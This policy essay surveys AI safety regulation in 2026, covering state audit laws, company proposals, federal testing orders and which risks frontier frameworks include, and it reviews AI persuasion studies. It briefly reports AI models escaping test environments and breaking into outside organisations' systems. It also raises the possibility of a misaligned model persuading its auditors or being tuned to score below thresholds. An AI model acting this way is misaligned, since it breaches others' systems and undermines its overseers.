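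California has started to build an AI auditing profession. Several state bills had proposed outside audits, but by July 2026 none with such a requirement had become law. A committee analysis concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could conduct audits, which standards auditors should apply and how to keep them independent. On 9 September Governor Newsom signed two bills to address this. SB 813 establishes how outside verification organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The state will designate the verification organisations, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

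The two laws appear to provide for auditors without requiring any frontier developer to hire one. SB 813's sponsors described its standards as voluntary in a press release before the committee's July hearing, and the version then before the committee created no liability merely for failing to meet one. A 2025 California Legislature analysis of AB 1405 defined a "covered audit" as one that another state law requires. California's registry may therefore be most useful if the state later adds an audit requirement to SB 53. Until then, a company that needs an Illinois audit could perhaps use the registry to find a suitable firm.

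Legislators also considered having the state write the standards itself. The July version of SB 813 would have set up a seven-member commission to publish minimum standards for compliance with state law and "advanced" ones based on emerging best practice. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough about every field that uses AI. It preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. It also complained that the bill didn't make clear whether the standards would be advisory or binding, or whether the public could comment before they were adopted. The committee suggested adding staff or specialist working groups, and using a formal rulemaking process.

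The final law's title, as given in GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2026), mentions only independent verification organisations, but in July the official subject line began with the commission. The Chamber opposed audits because there were no standards, then opposed a body that would write some. These positions are consistent if the Chamber wants existing organisations to write the standards, but frontier models would change a great deal over the "many years" it had in mind.

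The shortage of auditors may be easier to solve than the shortage of standards. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so annual audits would mean about five a year, and the twice-yearly schedule in the Great American AI Act about ten. She points out that governments usually rely on private assessors when there are too many assessments to do themselves. With so few companies, government staff could do the audits, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest than a new private industry. The government would still need expertise held mostly by people inside the labs, and it would struggle to match the labs' pay.

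### Anthropic asks for a power to block

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June 2026. In an accompanying essay, its chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that it was time to "go beyond transparency", as Quartz reported. He compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed the Federal Aviation Administration as a model for regulating it. He said he had taken a stronger position because risks that had once been abstract were now "clearly here".

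This was a large change from the company's 2025 proposal, which required no audit, but not a complete reversal. In March 2024, Anthropic had said it expected some form of third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually. It argued then that nobody yet knew which standards were appropriate, and that the way to learn was to build a prototype of the system.

The new proposal covers companies that develop models requiring more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the California and Illinois laws. To be covered, a company must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Its models would need testing for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could make any of the other three worse. The agency in charge would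 review the coverage criteria at least once a year.

Anthropic's proposal would require these companies to engage at least one qualified evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and be able to question the company. It would then publish a review of whether the report was rigorous and the redactions were appropriate, including any disagreement with the company about the level of risk. The company generally couldn't restrict what the evaluator published, except for confidential information.

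An Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the evaluator Anthropic proposes would also independently assess how dangerous the company's model is. A company could therefore follow a vague framework fully and still receive a published assessment that its model was too risky.

Anthropic was less definite about what should happen next, and offered a set of options. A government agency could act in four situations:

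- The company hasn't completed and published the required documents or evaluations.
- The evaluator isn't qualified or has a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
- Either the company's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the company, stop it from releasing more models until it had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, lawmakers could make the agency go to court for each remedy. They could also bar it from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk.

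Under that last safeguard, the agency couldn't intervene if an evaluator had done the review properly and found no significant risk, even if the agency's own scientists disagreed. Companies would therefore have a strong incentive to choose lenient evaluators, a danger Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, at least in high-stakes cases. Evaluators could also be paid from a common industry fund, so that no company pays its own evaluator. Illinois has neither government assignment of evaluators nor a common fund.

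Anthropic's proposal is also less strict than the comparison with aviation suggests. A new type of airliner can't carry passengers until the regulator has certified it. Under the proposal, a company can release a model unless the agency steps in, and the evaluator reviews the company's latest risk report, which may be up to six months old. Amodei's essay calls for blocking models that fail high standards of safety, but the proposal doesn't clearly require an outside evaluation before each release.

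### OpenAI's test without a veto

OpenAI had published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, eight days earlier. OpenAI wanted Congress to build on the laws in California, New York and Illinois, including an annual independent audit. It also proposed mandatory evaluation of the most capable models before public release, starting once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had enough staff and expertise.

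OpenAI's test comes at a better time than Anthropic's, but has weaker consequences. CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a release. The company would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the company could release the model without penalty.

A respectable argument for this design is that it prevents one government office from deciding which models the public may use, an aim Khan accepts as legitimate. She objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests matching its funding to the number of evaluations or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. She also doubts that later penalties can make up for the missing veto, because a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe. OpenAI wanted companies to remain liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, but it didn't define the standard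 of care.

The two companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state rules on the same risks. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal, and only for the functions that Congress took over. If Congress overrode the state laws before CAISI could carry out evaluations, companies might face less outside checking for several years than they do now.

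In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted companies to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger security throughout a model's development. One of OpenAI's models had recently escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July Anthropic admitted that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations.

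These changes would fill a gap. The Illinois law, for example, counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that exposed data might not qualify unless the model had also deceived its developer. But OpenAI's August request would give companies more to do without giving outsiders any new way to check that work, so the June plan remains more important for outside checks.

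### Who can afford the rules, and who writes them

The largest companies can most easily afford outside examinations. Khan describes the audit and evaluation in OpenAI's plan as a tollbooth for a start-up entering the frontier tier. The burden on start-ups depends on the threshold, which OpenAI didn't specify. Illinois requires audits only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most new companies would pay nothing. Anthropic's spending threshold would cover some companies with little revenue, but a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can probably afford an evaluator. The cost argument is therefore fairly weak against rules with these thresholds, but it would become stronger if lawmakers lowered them or if training powerful models became much cheaper.

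Regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, is harder to dismiss. CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it examined, rely partly on their measurements, and need to hire their former employees, some of whom might hope to go back. Whoever designs the test for a dangerous ability largely decides which models count as dangerous, whatever the statute's wording. Khan thinks a powerful agency using standards written by industry would be worse than a less powerful one, because the companies' preferences would appear to have the government's approval.

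She would still let industry take part, since it has much of the knowledge. She would have the public body publish its methods, get independent experts to validate them and keep the final say over the text. Changes to binding rules would go through public consultation, and staff would face conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before taking a job with a company they had examined. OpenAI's plan proposes fast hiring from the industry but mentions neither safeguard for staff.

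## The case for keeping frameworks voluntary or confidential

Supporters of the voluntary view may still see value in frameworks, but they think compulsion or full publication would do more harm than good. President Trump takes the strongest position, that AI firms should police themselves. He said this when six AI companies signed a safety accord with him in September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta signed the accord, called it "a significant positive step" in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

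### The arguments against compulsion

One argument for voluntary frameworks is that companies publish them without being legally required to, as twelve had done before California's SB 53 took effect. Companies want to reassure customers, staff and governments, and they may promise more when there is no penalty for breaking a promise. But some companies don't publish frameworks, including several that had promised in Seoul to do so, and a voluntary system can do little more than embarrass them.

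Differing state laws also raise compliance costs. New York and California set different deadlines for reporting the same incident, and only Illinois will require an audit. The extra burden looks modest so far because the three laws are mostly alike otherwise. The argument supports a single national law at least as well as it supports having no law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing and tell the states to do nothing too.

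Early rules can also favour incumbents. Large developers can more easily afford to comply, and rules based on the practices of today's leading developers might fit newcomers badly. For example, a duty to monitor users suits a company that runs its model on its own servers, but not one that lets anyone download the weights. This is a reasonable worry about future rules, but a weaker objection to the three state laws, which exempt developers with smaller revenues from their framework requirements.

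General law already punishes some dishonesty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive practices that affect commerce, so the FTC might be able to act against a company that told customers about a safety test it never ran. The law firm Crowell & Moring observed in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (October 2026) that the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs were investigating alleged harms from AI more aggressively. But a ban on deception doesn't require a company that has said nothing about its safety practices to disclose them.

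The last argument is constitutional. The First Amendment limits the American government's power to make people and companies speak, and a company could argue that a compulsory framework forces it to take a position on disputed risks. This argument seems more plausible against a requirement to forecast catastrophe than against a requirement to report that a model broke into someone's network.

### The order of December 2025

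Trump turned several of these arguments into policy on 11 December 2025 with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He objected in it that "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" made compliance harder, particularly for start-ups.

The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the most onerous of these laws, including any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws.

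The order leaves room for compulsory disclosure. It told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would replace conflicting state rules, which suggests the administration doesn't oppose compelled publication on principle.

The order hasn't stopped states from regulating AI. SB 53 took effect three weeks later and remains in force, and New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws. The White House (2026) proposed a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, but Congress had not enacted it by July.

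### An invitation to submit models

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed a second order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a voluntary process for giving the government early access to powerful models. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads the technical work. Officials develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

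A developer can ask whether the order covers its model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. These partners get early access so that they can find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers use similar models. The public may have to wait longer than the partners. The order expressly gives officials no authority to create a licensing or preclearance requirement. Its tests cover only cyber abilities, so they provide no check on biological weapons.

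An earlier draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026). Trump cancelled the signing of an initial version because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

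Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order. But OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed mandatory evaluations that same month, so welcoming the order doesn't mean all three want frameworks to stay voluntary.

### The unpublished testing framework

The order required officials to work out the details within 60 days. The resulting framework differs from the ones companies write because it covers how the government will review their models. A White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, according to The Next Web. On 4 August, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the White House would show it only to participating companies.

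Some of the contents have leaked. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the government would store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several agencies would take part in the review. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented jointly on a draft. The companies wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, without government interference, and the White House agreed.

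Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework itself. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. One reason was its fear that the White House could favour some companies and punish others, as Allen explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

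By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, almost all blacked out, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On 30 October it refused to release another 30 records. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relies on the government's letter and index, reports that these include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. Officials argued that unauthorised disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". No court seems to have ruled on that claim, and the government does not appear to have published the framework since.

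#### Can the public judge a secret standard?

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit, asked the White House to release the framework. Tim Harper of the centre told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right made a similar request, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

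Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process was "productive". An outsider can't tell from this which abilities the government tested, how well Astra did or whether officials asked for changes. The government doesn't have to publish results, and companies don't have to say whether they took part. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that an evaluation is supposed to provide a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. The public can't give that opinion much weight without knowing how the evaluators reached it.

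Secrecy may also give incumbents the advantage that opponents of regulation fear. Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies have read the rules, while the White House left most open-source developers out of the preview. A smaller company that hopes to build a frontier model can't easily prepare for a review without knowing the terms.

There is also some doubt about how voluntary the process is. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days during the two months officials spent writing the framework. The government issued that order under a separate legal power, so the June order's ban on licensing offered no protection. A company that remembers the shutdown may not feel free to decline an invitation.

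The best reply is that the government learns things in private that it wouldn't learn in public. Semafor columnist Reed Albergotti compares AI to aircraft in the 1920s, before people had worked out how to make flying safe. He doubts that the government has a proper safety standard to hide. He thinks the scheme is really meant to give officials a "head start" on what is coming, which could help with cyber defence and attack and which they would want to keep private anyway.

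The withheld records give the case for confidentiality some support. According to Bot Mutiny, 28 of them are messages to AI companies identifying partners cleared for early access to a model, and the government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists. Companies would probably be less willing to share such lists if rivals could read them. That is a reason to protect the information companies hand over, but not a reason for the government to withhold the deadlines, the appeals process if there is one, or the types of ability that trigger a review.

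### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, brought the voluntary approach closer to the company frameworks. Trump signed it with OpenAI's president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

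The agreement has four layers:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

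The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards, and accepted that turning these steps into law might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It doesn't create a common auditor or specify a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. None of the four layers obliges a company to publish a framework or an auditor's findings. The Illinois law, by contrast, will make companies publish a redacted audit report.

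According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Until the auditors have done some work, the accord is weak evidence either way about whether companies will accept outside checks without a law.

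Voluntary cooperation also carries a legal risk, because rivals that agree on standards among themselves can face antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A standard set by law would reduce this risk.

Congress may now be less content with voluntary commitments. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but that what they will do about AI is still unclear. They would need Republican votes to override a presidential veto, and some Republicans might supply them. On 10 November, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to submit powerful models to the NSA before deployment. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA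 Resources* reports that companies would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations in order to deploy, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

### Compulsion and secrecy are separate questions

People often run together the claim that the law shouldn't compel publication and the claim that some information shouldn't be public at all. A government can require a document and keep it secret, or leave a company free to publish one voluntarily. All four combinations already exist:

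| | Public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Required by law | The frameworks that SB 53 makes large developers publish | The risk summaries that SB 53 makes them send to California's emergency office |
| Voluntary | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The White House testing framework |

The case for keeping some things secret is strong. Suppose a company uses a classifier, a program that scans requests for signs of misuse, to block questions about a dangerous virus. If the company published the exact phrases that trigger the classifier, an attacker could word the questions differently. If it published the steps its model took to break into a particular kind of power-plant software during a test, it would be giving instructions to the criminal gang in the earlier example. The company can disclose that it has a classifier, or that the model passed a dangerous threshold, without publishing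 these details.

Supporters of all three views can accept this. Disclosure laws allow redactions, an outside examiner can read the full text without releasing it, and a company that publishes voluntarily can leave out the dangerous parts. Agreeing on who decides what counts as dangerous is harder, because a company or government could use security as an excuse to hide a weak test.

De Mooy suggests making the thresholds for AI public and keeping the tests secret, following a precedent in American export controls. Those controls have long published the technical limits that bring a product under the rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government keeps its methods of assessment classified. The analogy isn't perfect, because anyone can count the bits in a key, but a model's measured ability to hack depends on how well someone tests it. A developer could also tune a model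 to score just below a public limit. That might justify keeping the exact score and the test questions secret, but the government could still publish a plain description of the abilities it considers dangerous.

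## Which risks belong in a framework, and the dispute over misinformation

A company is committed to testing for a risk only if its framework lists it. Almost every framework lists biological weapons and cyberattacks, but very few list misinformation, which is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person spreading it. Those that do usually cover the narrower risk of harmful manipulation, the use of a model to change beliefs or behaviour at scale in ways that cause severe harm.

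### How companies choose

OpenAI has published the most explicit test for including a risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company measures a "Tracked Category" of ability with each major release and prepares safeguards for it. To qualify, an ability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from frontier AI to severe harm.
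2. **Measurable.** The company can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** At least one plausible threat model ends with thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or with hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could cause the harm on that scale, at that cost or with those skills using the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

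An ability that fails a criterion can still become a Research Category, which means that OpenAI works on threat models and tests for it but sets no threshold. In April 2025, the company moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked list to this group, even though a nuclear bomb could kill thousands of people. OpenAI explained that would-be bomb makers face large physical barriers, such as getting fissile material, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

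These criteria may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still applying the old version on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyber abilities. The October and early November posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page don't include a replacement.

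Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, starts with the catastrophic outcomes the company wants to prevent, then lists the scenarios that could lead to each one and the abilities a model would need in each scenario. Meta reasons that the outcomes will stay much the same while the models keep changing. Its criteria for including an outcome are close to OpenAI's, and OpenAI says Meta's earlier framework helped inspire its own. Meta has four criteria because it doesn't list measurability separately. Instead, it counts a risk as plausible only if the company can simulate a scenario that leads to it.

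Google discloses less about how it chooses risks. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company considers a wide range of risks, using internal lists, its own experts and outside research, and then decides which could be severe. But it publishes no checklist for that decision, so outsiders can't easily tell why a risk was included or left out.

### Known and unknown risks

A list of risks contains only harms that somebody has already imagined. People can find risks missing from the list by examining the model itself or things that have gone wrong. For example, a company might give ten testers a new model for two weeks and tell them only to look for something alarming. One of them might discover that the model can fly a swarm of cheap drones, which a test for biological weapons would never have revealed.

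The criteria favour known risks, because a risk can't be judged plausible or measurable until someone has described how it would happen and designed a test. Companies therefore need a separate category for risks they only partly understand. OpenAI uses its Research Categories for this, and Meta has a section on emerging risks that includes drone swarms and attacks through power grids or water plants.

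Meta also holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes and designs tests for any they find, though it admits that it can't anticipate everything. Google says it continues to assess whether other kinds of risk belong in its framework. These are sensible promises, but they leave each company to decide how hard to look for new risks, and a company that looks less will list fewer of them.

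### What is on the lists

The table below adds xAI's framework, the European Code of Practice and a Chinese framework to those of the four largest American developers. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, published the Chinese one in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing.

| Framework | Biological and chemical | Cyber | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Manipulation |
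|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tracked | Tracked | Several Research Categories | Tracked, as self-improvement | Removed |
| Anthropic, voluntary policy and compliance framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, with sabotage | Yes, in the voluntary policy | Not among the risks it announced |
| Google, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, under misalignment | Yes | Yes, marked "exploratory" |
| Meta, April 2026 | Yes | Yes, including large-scale scams | Yes | As a route to loss of control | Not listed |
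| xAI, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Shanghai AI Lab, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | As part of loss of control | Yes |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | As an ability that can add to other risks | Yes |

All seven frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and some form of losing control of a model. Much of the disagreement over automated AI research is about how to classify it, since Meta and Shanghai AI Lab treat it as one way of losing control rather than as a separate risk. There is also disagreement about whether to cover manipulation at all, and four of the five American companies leave it out.

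The European Code narrows this gap in practice. It requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, so they have to consider manipulation for models they sell in Europe, even though their best-known frameworks don't mention it as a category. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois don't have the same effect, because their shared definition of catastrophic risk excludes manipulation.

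The cyber section of Meta's list covers large-scale scams, including "pig butchering", in which a scammer spends weeks winning a victim's trust online before persuading them to hand over their savings. These scams are manipulation by almost any definition, yet the framework does not cover a model that persuades thousands of people to believe a false story about an election. Meta probably treats the two differently because investigators can add up the money stolen in scams.

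### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

The first version of OpenAI's framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, treated persuasion as a catastrophic risk and made it one of four tracked categories. In his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Critical threshold for persuasion, which a model would have reached by producing content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

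OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025 and gave two main reasons. It said the framework covered only risks that met its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It also thought many of the problems needed "solutions at a systemic or societal level". A single company can stop its own model from helping to make a virus, for example, but can do little about how readily the public believes false claims.

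The second reason is a good argument for additional measures but a weak one for removing the category, since society also has to defend itself against pandemics and cyberattacks, and OpenAI tracks both. The first reason depends on how strictly OpenAI applies its criteria, and the company didn't publish an assessment of persuasion against each criterion.

Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework divided safety experts. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to newer dangers such as models that copy themselves, while others worried about the changes. Mowshowitz found the case for removing persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he argued that OpenAI had been unusual in covering persuasion at all, so removing it left a gap that other companies' frameworks didn't fill.

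### What happens to misinformation outside the framework

OpenAI still has rules on misinformation in other documents. Its usage policies restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, prohibited the manipulation of political views when the company removed the category. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values that include honesty and human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully follow the new version.

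OpenAI also investigates misuse and publishes reports on the influence operations it finds, which are organised attempts to sway a population while hiding who is behind them. The company supports labels that show where content came from, and sits on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that develops a standard for attaching a record of origin to images, video and other media.

None of these measures replaces a framework. The usage policies and threat reports don't require OpenAI to measure how persuasive a new model is before releasing it, and they don't define what level would be too high. Labels help with faked photographs, but much less with a chatbot that argues well in an hour-long private conversation.

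A promise in the Model Spec about political manipulation also has weaker legal backing, because SB 53's duty to follow a framework probably doesn't cover it. OpenAI could drop the promise more easily than a test for biological weapons.

### Google, Brussels and Washington

Google kept manipulation in its framework. A model reaches the threshold for this risk if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google warns that research on the risk is at an early stage and that the threshold may change a great deal.

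Google doesn't say how large a change must be to count as substantial or which contexts count. It recommends only moderate security for the weights of a model that reaches the threshold, because it argues that this kind of harm develops slowly and that society can defend itself. OpenAI's fifth criterion treats slow, reparable harm as a reason to exclude a risk, while Google treats the same features as a reason to include it with lighter protection. Google's approach shows that a company can track manipulation without treating it as a biological threat.

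The European Code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions. The EU's AI Act also bans some manipulative uses of AI. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) notes that this ban applies only where a practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

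The American government moved the other way in July 2025, when the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework. The instruction appears in a passage of the administration's AI Action Plan about protecting free speech. NIST's framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI, so companies can still cover misinformation in their own frameworks, but the instruction gives American companies a political reason to avoid the word.

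### A virus and an election put through the same criteria

Two hypothetical cases show where OpenAI's criteria separate misinformation from the risks it tracks. In the first, a small group with basic training in biology uses a model to engineer and release a contagious virus. In the second, a foreign government uses a model to run 50,000 fake accounts. For several months before a close election, the accounts hold friendly private conversations with voters and tell them whatever lies will sway them.

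| Criterion | Engineered virus | Disinformation campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes. Biologists know the stages in outline | Passes. The accounts win trust, some voters change their minds and a close result flips |
| Measurable | Mostly passes. Testers can check how much a model helps at each stage, though they can't test a real attack | Partly passes. Testers can measure how far a conversation moves an opinion, but not how far it moves an election |
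| Severe | Passes. Thousands of people could die | Unclear. A stolen election is neither an injury nor a sum of money, although the winner might start a war |
| Net new | Passes if the group couldn't have done it with the tools of 2021 | Probably passes. Governments used fake accounts before 2021, but needed a person to hold each conversation |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes. Nobody can recall a virus that is already spreading | Mixed. Opponents have months to reply and platforms can delete the accounts, but a country can rarely rerun an election |

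The two cases differ mainly on severity. OpenAI measures severity by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, whereas the main harm of a stolen election is to self-government. The campaign could still cause deaths indirectly, but each extra step between the campaign and the deaths makes the harm harder to predict and to test for.

A different campaign would fit the criteria better. If the accounts persuaded parents to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic, thousands of children might die, and doctors could count the deaths. "Persuasion" is a broad category, and some threats within it seem to come close to meeting all five criteria. OpenAI could have kept those threats and dropped the rest.

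OpenAI also seems to be more flexible about self-improvement. Faster AI research injures nobody directly, but OpenAI tracks it because a sudden acceleration could have severe but "hard-to-predict" consequences, including the loss of human control. A similar argument supports tracking persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that a model with the wrong goals could use persuasion on its auditors. A very persuasive model might weaken the safeguards against every other risk.

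### How persuasive the models are

Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran the best test so far of whether AI is more persuasive than skilled people. Their four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with either a person or an AI model that was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group, who had chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

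To find strong human persuaders, the researchers held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

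| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion caused by the humans, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved opinions by about 13 points, and no individual human did better than its average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up in favour, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various human groups. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Giving away money is a stronger sign of persuasion than moving a slider on a screen.

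The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A company could therefore make a model less persuasive by making it slower and briefer, but this would also make it worse at explaining anything.

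These results are strong evidence about persuasion but weaker evidence about misinformation. The researchers told the AI to persuade people by giving them information, and a well-informed argument for a policy is a normal part of politics. The participants had also agreed to a conversation, while most people ignore messages from strangers. The researchers measured opinions just after the conversation, so we don't know how many people would still agree on polling day. Even at face value, the results are far below OpenAI's old Critical threshold. About half of the people who disagreed with the AI still weren't on its side by the end, and nobody had asked them to act against their own interests.

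#### Testing for manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind have tried to measure manipulation separately from ordinary persuasion. They define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

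The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as steering someone towards a particular choice. They told one version to use specific manipulative tactics and another to pursue the goal without inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model. All participants then had chances to act on their conclusions, including by committing money.

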